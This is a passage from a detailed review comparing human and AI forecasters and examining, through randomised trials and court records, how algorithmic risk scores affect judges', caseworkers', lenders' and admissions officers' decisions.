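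This happened sooner than the superforecasters had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median prediction, in a survey published that February, was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. Several added that an AI win would not mean much, because many questions reward access to data and because, with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually win by luck.

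#### A human score from 2024

Within weeks, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. The paper objects that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024, when they largely worked alone and did little to update their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams outperform individuals. The AI systems have since answered other questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute concedes becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

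The objection is sound, but it barely applies to the Metaculus results, because the Pros there answered the same questions as the bots in the same week, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as reporting that the Metaculus Pros beat the bots "by a large margin", which was right for mid-2025 but not for 2026.

#### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for each market question, so a system could score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, calculates the score a system would get by copying the prices. The scores below use the benchmark's own index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100 after adjusting for difficulty, so higher is better.

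| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The ordinary models were nearly useless on these questions without the price, and even when they had it, they did worse than if they had copied it exactly. Copying cannot explain why Cassi's system and the superforecasters tied at the top, since both scored well above what copying the price would have scored. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

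It is uncertain whether the top two really beat the market. Dominus tested 527 entries and found 442 significantly worse than the market and, after a correction for running so many tests, none significantly better. The test was somewhat harsher than the headline claim about "the price they were shown" suggests, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one entrants saw. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were both significantly better than the market. Dominus thinks it fair to omit the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. That reasoning is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which attracted attention by topping the same leaderboard.

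Good Judgment points to another test, in which the Financial Times compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market, while the superforecasters did better. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but it makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and a few correct forecasts cannot show whether such confidence is justified.

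#### Time limits

The Pros had two days for each question in Q2 2025 and three in spring 2026. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes before a question closed, when they could use the most recent news. More time might have given the Pros a larger lead, but a shortage of time cannot explain why their lead shrank almost to nothing in spring 2026, when they had an extra day.

Buyers also pay for speed. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, whereas the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. An agency with 500 questions could not afford the superforecasters even if they were slightly more accurate.

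### Whether people still add anything

People and machines that forecast equally well can still do better together if they make different mistakes, as the theory section showed.

The largest early test was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran in the late 2010s. One entry, SAGE, showed volunteers statistical forecasts and then combined the volunteers' answers with the machine's. Benjamin and colleagues reported in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023) that SAGE was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine forecasts. Statistical models at the time mostly extended past trends in figures such as prices, and could not process news articles. The result shows that even a crude model helped people forecast, but not whether people would improve a modern model's forecasts.

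#### Good and bad assistants

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how discussing forecasts with a language model affects ordinary people's predictions. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online predicted the end-of-year values of six quantities, including the dollar's value in roubles, the number of commercial flights in operation and the Bitcoin network's computing speed. One group had a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, the usual frequencies of events. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot instructed not to make forecasts.

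The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% relative to the control group, and the deliberately bad one reduced it by 28%. Yet when the bad assistant was asked directly, its own predictions were 46% too high for flights and 471% too high for migrants crossing the Mediterranean.

Much of the bad assistant's success came from the Bitcoin question, which many people misunderstood, apparently confusing computing speed with price. The bad assistant suggested much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than the original, but it is more plausible.

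Even so, a 29% improvement from bad advice needs explaining. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that most people have no idea how many flights operate on a given day, so even a figure 46% too high is far better than a wild guess. If so, the study provides little evidence about how such advice would affect experts, who already know roughly what the answer should be.

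The bad assistant may also have made the group's median forecasts worse while improving individual ones. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecasts of people who used the assistant had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the control group. Taking the median cancels out much of the error in individual guesses, but not an error that everyone has taken from the same assistant. The pattern reverses when the Bitcoin question is included, so the result suggests a risk but does not establish it.

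The experiment does not show whether people improved on the assistant's own forecasts. It also does not compare them with people working alone, because the control group had a weak chatbot, and struggling with it might have made their forecasts worse.

#### Combining AI with the market

Averaging avoids some of these problems because nobody has to judge the advice. Tiwari and colleagues combined existing forecasts with those of weaker language models. This improved the forecasts most where a market had few traders or a crowd had few forecasters, presumably because the price in a busy market already reflects most of what a model could add.

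The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, searches the news, makes several forecasts and uses a supervising model to reconcile them. Its developers reported in 2025 that it matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than the market price on questions from heavily traded prediction markets. A combination of its forecast and the market price was more accurate than the price alone.

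Bots now trade on prediction markets, so prices in 2026 already reflect some machine forecasting. FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi whenever its AI disagrees with the price, and one of the developers of another AI forecaster, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, the Hindustan Times reported. This trading makes it increasingly hard to defend the common reading of the results above as evidence that humans and AI do better together, because that reading treats the market price as the human forecast.

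#### Ming's pilot

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) studied how people use AI to forecast. The pilot put 78 students and local adults in Berkeley, California, into teams of three, and fourteen of the 26 teams could use a language model. Each team discussed ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and then each member gave a forecast. Afterwards, Ming sorted the AI users into three styles. "Automators" adopted the model's answer, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning its reasoning and their own. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25.

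| Forecaster | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Four AI models alone, average | none | 5.5 |
| Best AI models alone (GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro) | none | 4.6 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Market price | none | 3.5 |

People who used AI to check a prior guess did worse than people with no AI, and worse than they would have done by answering 50% to every question. The nine Cyborgs had a lower average error than any of the four models. Their average error of 3.8 was slightly higher than the market's 3.5, although Ming writes that they "matched or exceeded" the market.

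If the Validators' result held up, it would matter for human oversight, since many courts ask judges to check a judgement against a score. It would also be in some tension with Green and Chen's finding that people use a score better when they make their own forecast first. But the pilot is too small to support strong conclusions. The group sizes of 24, 9 and 9 are consistent with each team of three having been classified as a whole, in which case each of the small groups had only three teams. Teams also answered different random sets of questions, so a few easy or hard ones could have changed the scores considerably.

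Ming also assigned the styles after the fact, based on how people worked, and the Cyborgs scored much higher on intellectual humility and curiosity, so they might have forecast well in any style. And because the questions were live contracts with public prices, anyone who looked up the price could have scored about 3.5 without reasoning. The paper mentions no safeguard against this. Ming calls the findings preliminary and promises a larger trial that assigns styles where possible, which is needed to tell whether the style itself improves forecasts.

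#### How skilled forecasters work now

Some skilled forecasters now work with AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told reporters that he treats the company's AI like another professional forecaster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written for Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that AI can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The system also misses connections and cannot open some web pages, weaknesses that a person could correct.

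This complicates the tournament results, because a "human" forecast in 2026 may be partly AI-generated. If the Pros used AI for research and still only matched the bots, their own judgement added less than their score suggests. None of these studies compares a strong bot's forecasts with the same forecasts after strong forecasters have revised them, which would be the most useful test for an agency.

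### What tournaments leave out

Tournament questions use public information. An intelligence analyst may also have an intercepted message or a source inside a ministry, which could outweigh any difference in general skill. The most important national security judgements are often classified, as Friedman notes, so outsiders cannot score them. A secure AI system could read the same secret files, but nobody has published a test comparing analysts with such a system.

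Questions must also be precise enough to score. A minister who wants to know whether a neighbouring government is stable has to ask something like whether its president will leave office by 1 June, which may not address the minister's concern. The scores do not measure skill at turning a vague worry into a useful question. Even with careful wording, Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 spring questions. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench includes "market questions", such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which are very different from what its clients ask.

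Tournament horizons are also short. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, while a defence ministry may need forecasts for the next ten years. Riviere thinks human judgement is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they act. A caseworker has to estimate the risk to a child who stays at home and the risk to the same child in care, but will see only one of the two outcomes. The selective labels problem therefore recurs whenever a forecast depends on a choice. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expected steady improvement but thought AI still trailed the best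 superforecasters on such questions.

Finally, tournament entrants do not have to persuade anyone. A decision-maker given a probability of 30% will want to know why it is not 10% and what would change it. Telling the Future argues that probabilities alone have been more useful to researchers than to decision-makers, and that AI could help because it can answer follow-up questions at length. However, a fluent explanation may not reflect how the AI reached its probability, and the tournaments do not test whether it does. Metaculus chooses its Pros partly for how clearly they explain their reasoning, but scores them against the bots only on their probabilities.

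## Randomised trials in courts, child protection and other institutions

In a randomised trial in a working institution, officials receive an algorithm's score for a randomly chosen set of cases. They decide every case as they normally would, using any information they have that was not given to the algorithm. They can meet the defendant, which laboratory participants never do, and they have to act on their forecasts, which tournament entrants do not.

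Ordinary court records also cover real decisions, but it is hard to isolate a score's effect from them. A county that adopts a score may change its bail rules in the same year, and the cases in which judges override a score differ from the rest in unrecorded ways. Random assignment makes cases with and without a score alike on average, even in unrecorded facts, so a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the score.

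Randomised trials are rare in these institutions, partly because professionals see little need for them. James Greiner of Harvard Law School, who helped run the trial described next, told the Center for Justice Innovation's *New Thinking* podcast that lawyers tend to think their judgements are too good to need much investigation. Many people also dislike giving something to one group and withholding it from another. Trials are slow, too. Dane County, Wisconsin, began its trial in 2017 and heard the final results in January 2024. By then, the county had spent four years printing the risk score for all eligible defendants in custody. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that change as soon as random assignment ended.

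### The Dane County trial

The trial tested the PSA, the nine-factor points table from the shoplifting example. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the record behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not see the case numbers in advance, so they could not steer a case into either group.

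In both groups the court commissioner acting as judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from the lawyers, sometimes about the defendant's job and family. The commissioner mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. In one hearing reported by the Associated Press (2019), the defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The commissioner said it was a close call, followed the PSA and ordered a signature bond.

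The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The percentages below are based on the counts for this interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
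| Judge chose a signature bond when the recommendation was a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who could not see the score made the recommended decision in 70% of cases. Showing them the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. An agency that looked only at how often judges agreed with the score would therefore greatly overestimate its influence.

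### Counting errors that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or set cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. The second kind can't be observed because of the selective labels problem, but random assignment makes it possible to calculate how much the score changed the rate of these errors.

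The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper can be used to estimate how much the score changed the error rate, although the rate itself is unknown. Without the score, 22.4% of defendants received a signature bond and then had a new arrest. With it, 21.3% did, so these visible errors fell by 1.1 points. Because the groups were formed at random, the share of defendants who would have avoided a new arrest on a signature bond should be about the same in both. Each of those defendants received either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was a hidden error. Correct bonds rose from 52.4% of cases to 53.1%, so hidden errors must have fallen by about 0.7 points. In total, the error rate fell by about 1.7 points.

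A change of that size could easily be due to chance. In slightly updated data, and after adjusting for differences between cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. They also found no sign that judges who saw the score were good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

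### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

The court never let the score decide a case, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every defendant. When the judge's decision matched the recommendation, both were right or wrong together. When the judge gave a signature bond but the score recommended cash bail, the defendant's later conduct shows which was right. When the judge set cash bail but the score recommended a signature bond, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. There were 89 such defendants among those whose scores the judge did not see. Assuming that all of them would have been arrested again gives the worst case for the score, and assuming that none would have been gives the best. Comparing the two randomised groups narrows this range.

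Following the score alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge, with generally no significant difference in mistaken signature bonds. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%.

That harshness depends on the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct as well as on the forecasts, so the county could make the recommendation more lenient without changing any forecasts. A fairer test of forecasting skill would be to adjust the formula until it recommended cash bail as often as judges set it, and then compare errors. The judges might still do better, since they had the police account and the lawyers' information, but the existing comparison cannot separate the effect of better information from that of greater leniency.

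In the published version, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) report that decisions by the score alone are less accurate than human ones. For new arrests, however, the data across all defendants clearly favour the judge only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest. This corresponds to an F / (F + M) threshold of 64%, above which cash bail is required. With equal weights, the comparison is inconclusive overall but goes against the score for non-white defendants. The data do not favour the score alone at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

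Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judges. But Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, and it did not have the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model with the whole file would do.

### What the null result leaves open

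A finding of no significant change is informative only if the trial could have detected a worthwhile change. For the simple calculation above, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, so the data are compatible with the score preventing nine errors in every 100 cases or adding five. The adjusted estimates may be somewhat more precise. Agreement rose by only 5.6 points, so even if every extra agreement had corrected an error, the improvement would have been smaller than the margin. The interim trial could have ruled out a very large benefit or harm, but not a modest improvement that would still be useful.

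*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) covers the full trial, which had more cases, and reports that the score changed decisions, most visibly for riskier defendants. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%, replaced mostly by cash bail of $500 or less. Yet 28% of defendants in the group with scores had a new arrest, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either. Since decisions did change, the lack of significant effects on these outcomes cannot be explained simply by judges ignoring the score.

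Griffin and colleagues suggest two other explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

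If that estimate is right, even a perfect forecast could not have prevented much misconduct. Among people with a score of 5, the printout moved 13 in 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail could deter 5% of those 13, the change would prevent misconduct by fewer than one person in 100. The null result for arrests is therefore weak evidence about whether judges can use a forecast well. It may be better evidence against cash bail, though Griffin and colleagues call both explanations their best guess.

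The design could also have hidden part of the effect. The same judges handled cases with and without printouts, so a judge who learned from the printouts which records signal risk could have applied that lesson to the other cases. This would make the groups more alike and the score's effect look smaller. Imai and colleagues tried to limit such spillovers by using only first arrests, and they found no evidence that one case's assignment affected another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design can change the estimated effect on decisions. The simulation depends on assumptions about how judges behave, so it doesn't show that the design distorted this trial.

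Averages can also hide opposite effects in different groups. In the interim data, Imai and colleagues found evidence they call suggestive that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. Only about a fifth of the defendants were women.

### A child protection score

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills found clearer benefits in *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022). Their trial at an American child protection agency randomised whether workers could see an algorithm's risk score for a child when they discussed whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. When workers could see the score, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities in the agency's contact with families narrowed.

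Hospital injuries are a good outcome to measure because hospitals record them whether or not the agency investigates. The agency's own findings of abuse would be a much worse measure, since it can confirm abuse only in cases it investigates. Injuries are still an imperfect measure, because many have nothing to do with abuse and much neglect never puts a child in hospital.

The workers did not get these results by simply following the score. Their discussion notes suggest that, with the score summarising the family's history, they paid more attention to the details of the new allegation. The score may have left them more time to consider information that they had and the algorithm did not. If so, an agency that judged its staff by how often they agreed with the score would discourage the behaviour that made it useful. But Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, not what workers paid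 attention to, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

### Lenders who could adjust the model

The trials described so far randomised the algorithm's advice and kept human discretion fixed. In *Machine + Man* (2020), Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta instead randomised that discretion, which tests more directly whether a human reviewer improves decisions. Lenders on a credit platform already received a model's recommendation. The experiment gave a randomly chosen group a slider to adjust it, and these lenders made better lending decisions than those without the slider.

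Private information could explain the improvement. For example, a lender may know that a customer has just lost its biggest buyer, but the loss might not appear in the model's data for months. Discretion would not necessarily improve every credit model, since a reviewer of small online loans may see only the application form that the model has already processed.

### Two scores for the same applicant

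An algorithm's score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the person, such as which years of data its designers used. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether these arbitrary choices affect experts' decisions. Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would be unethical, so they trained two models of similar accuracy for a selective American university, one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two. The models' AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88 on a set of earlier applicants, but their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 people in the experiment. Admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

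The scores predicted whether the university would admit an applicant rather than how well the applicant would do there, so they are not strictly risk forecasts. Officers used them mainly to decide which files needed attention. The officers also read recommendation letters, which were not inputs to either model.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an extra percentage point would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter, which would matter to most applicants.

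In the breakdown, among the 1,099 applicants whom the first model scored three points higher than the second, officers admitted 5.3% when they saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. The paper lists this as a negative effect, apparently because of a reversed sign. Even with the sign corrected, the results are not consistent, because at a gap of five points officers admitted fewer applicants when they saw the higher score. Some large differences will arise by chance among so many small groups, but the evidence that the score had no influence is still weaker than the paper suggests.

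Lee and colleagues acknowledge that even a true null result could be explained in two ways. Officers may have used the score sensibly while discounting small differences, or they may have hardly used it. Hardly using it would protect applicants from an arbitrary score, but it would also prevent an accurate one from helping. A reviewer who sees a single score usually cannot tell how much of it reflects the applicant and how much reflects the choice of training data.

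### Why some tools changed outcomes

A score can improve outcomes only if it changes decisions and those decisions affect what happens next. In Dane County, the score changed decisions modestly, but the changes may have had no effect on outcomes because cash bail deterred so few people. In the admissions experiment, the score barely changed decisions, if at all. Child protection workers were choosing whom to investigate, and an investigation can lead to services for a family or to a child's removal from a dangerous home, so a better choice had more chance of preventing harm.

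The quality of the information may also matter. The PSA adds up a few facts that judges in Dane County could often learn from the lawyers anyway, and its scores did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk defendants there. A child protection score can condense years of records that workers have little time to read. In the lending experiment, the people supplied information that the algorithm lacked. These differences are plausible explanations, but none of the trials varied them, and four trials in four fields cannot show which matters most.

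The Dane County and child protection trials also could not show what would happen if an agency removed its reviewers, because a person made the decision in every case. An agency that must keep human review could still randomise how reviewers work, for example by asking a randomly chosen half to record their own estimate before they see the score. This change has given mixed results in the laboratory, and such a trial would test it in real cases.

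## Court and child protection records: what overrides do to accuracy

Trials like Dane County's are rare, but courts and child protection agencies keep records of every case they decide, often including both the algorithm's recommendation and the official's decision. It is hard to tell from these records whether overrides make decisions more accurate, because an override often prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

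### The missing outcomes

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants. The judge releases 800 and jails the other 200. Of the 800 released, 80 (10%) miss court. The judge's records cannot show how many of the 200 jailed defendants would have missed court if released, so anywhere from none to all of the overrides may have been unnecessary. Following the algorithm would have led to between 80 and 280 missed hearings.

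An analyst who wants to find out whether a judge had useful private information cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because that assumes the judge had none.

Differences between judges offer a way out. In many courts the shift rota largely determines which judge a defendant sees, so each judge gets a similar mix of people. Suppose a second judge sees another 1,000 such defendants and is more lenient:

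| | Released | Missed court | Rate among those released | Possible missed hearings if all 1,000 were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 800 | 80 | 10% | 80 to 280 |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 108 | 12% | 108 to 208 |
| Trend continued to full release | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 140 |

Because the two caseloads are alike, the lenient judge's narrower range also applies to the strict judge's defendants. To get a single figure, the analyst extends the trend between the two judges. The rate of missed hearings rose by two points when the share released rose by ten, so it should reach 14% if everyone is released. That would be 140 missed hearings, 60 more than under the strict judge. About 60 of the 200 people the strict judge jailed would therefore have missed court, or 30%, three times the rate among those released. The strict judge could tell risky defendants from safe ones, although about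 140 of the 200 jailed would have turned up.

The weak point is the assumption that the trend continues in a straight line. This matters less when some judges release nearly everyone, because the trend then has to be extended only slightly beyond the data.

Another method avoids extending the line. The analyst starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and uses the algorithm to pick the 100 riskiest to jail. If 40 of those 100 missed court, then 68 of the remaining 800 did, a rate of 8.5%. The strict judge also released 800 people, but 10% of them missed court, so the algorithm chose better. The method requires no guesses about people who were in jail because it only removes people from the group the lenient judge released.

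### Aims that the score leaves out

A judge who departs from the score may not be making a mistake, even when every outcome is known. A judge might release a high-risk mother because jail would send her children into care, or detain a low-risk man because his victim is terrified. An analyst who counts only missed hearings would record both decisions as errors. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, because the analyst's measure leaves out something the judge values.

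Comparing a judge and an algorithm at the same release rate keeps the judge from looking less accurate just for being stricter than the county. It does not help if the judge cares more about some defendants than others. Researchers can check whether their results hold for other outcomes, such as violent crime, or study a court where the law allows only one aim.

### Judges in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to bail decisions in New York City. The study trained a model made of many decision trees on past cases, then simulated what would have happened if the model had decided whom to jail. It would have reduced missed court hearings by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with the same number of missed hearings. The study measured missed hearings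 because New York law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Every category of crime also fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Much of the potential gain came from defendants at the top of the risk range. Judges released nearly half of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released then missed court. Stricter judges jailed more of this group but also jailed extra people whose predicted risk was fairly low, so the same jail places could have prevented more missed hearings.

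The simulation lets the model decide every case, so it does not show how much of the improvement would survive judges' overrides.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, examined what can be proved from the records without assuming how judges weigh the two kinds of error. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains the approach in a report that applies it to the same New York data. The analyst first supposes that the judge forecasts accurately, has private information and releases anyone whose risk falls below a personal threshold. The analyst then looks for decisions that no such judge could have made.

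For example, suppose that 40% of the people a judge releases with a pending charge miss court. If the judge forecasts accurately, the judge's threshold must be at least 40%, since everyone released was below it. Now suppose the same judge jails people without a pending charge, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 30% of them would have missed court. The threshold must then be 30% or less. No single threshold fits both rates, whatever private information the judge had, so the judge must be misjudging the risk of at least one group.

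Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. The figure is a minimum because a judge can forecast badly without producing such a contradiction. It is much less dramatic than the simulated crime reductions, but it rests on weaker assumptions. The estimate still depends on the judge applying the same threshold to both groups, because a judge who deliberately gives one group more leniency could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

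### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers judges who had an algorithm and could override it, whereas the judges in the New York research did not have the algorithm they were compared with. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020.

The city's tool is a points table like the PSA, with scores from 1 to 6 for missed hearings and new arrests. The judge also receives a recommendation, which is to detain anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. They did not ignore the tool, though. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.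 (Such a switch may also change how much blame a judge risks, and Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found effects consistent with this.)

Two features of the court make the comparison unusually reliable. By law, its judges may consider only the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest, which Angelova and colleagues together call misconduct. This reduces the omitted payoff problem, although a judge may still have other aims. Judges also usually decide before the hearing, from a written report. The researchers had those reports, so they could see most of what the judge knew, including facts the algorithm did not use.

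Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They estimated the missing outcomes by extending the trend from strict to lenient judges, as in the example above, and repeated this for a series of cut-offs on the risk score. Without random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

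In one estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The typical judge overrode more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 42% to 97%. The finding that judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. It held when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. In every subgroup of defendants they tried, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

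A related result is that 15.9% of the people the judges released committed misconduct, while the estimate for releasing everybody is 14.7%. Taken literally, the judges would have had a lower misconduct rate if they had never jailed anyone. The gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the second figure, however, so it is weak evidence that the judges were jailing the wrong people on balance. (Releasing everyone would also mean more misconduct in total, because more people would be free to commit it.)

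The gap between the judges and the algorithm widened when Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points table with a machine-learning model like the one used in the New York research. Misconduct would have fallen by another 0.4 percentage points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm would have risen to 95%.

#### What the better judges did differently

Luck explained only part of the difference between judges. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

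Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into more skilled and less skilled groups. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a county could not have identified its best judges from override rates. Experience, sex, race, party and having a law degree did not predict skill either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group, perhaps because police work rewards quick decisions, though the researchers found no clear explanation.

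The groups also treated the recorded facts alike. For example, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than others with the same score. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm, and the two imitations performed almost identically. The skilled judges did better than their imitation and the less skilled judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that whatever the skilled judges added to the recorded facts improved their decisions (U in the earlier model), while whatever the others added made theirs worse (ε).

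The reports show some of this extra material. Less skilled judges were more reluctant than skilled judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though such factors did predict misconduct.

The less skilled judges also seemed to react more to violent crimes by people on pretrial release. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges ruled after handling a case in which someone already on release had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, the less skilled judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed, though with these sample sizes the difference between the two groups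 could be due to chance. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not detectably fall, so the extra caution appears to have achieved little.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race, when deciding whether to set money bail. Their decisions fit what they reported. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail than other judges at the same risk score, 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision.

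That last pattern complicates the claim that these judges were better forecasters. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, a judge who orders more of them will have a lower misconduct rate even without choosing better whom to release. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may explain part of the skilled judges' advantage. An agency that wanted to learn from these judges would need to know how much the conditions contributed, because it could add treatment to the algorithm's recommendations without giving anyone more power to override them.

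Letting only the skilled judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably. Angelova and colleagues instead suggest teaching judges which facts to consider, or adding the useful private information to the algorithm. The second suggestion would work only for facts that someone can record consistently, such as a diagnosis or an income.

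### Sentencing in Virginia

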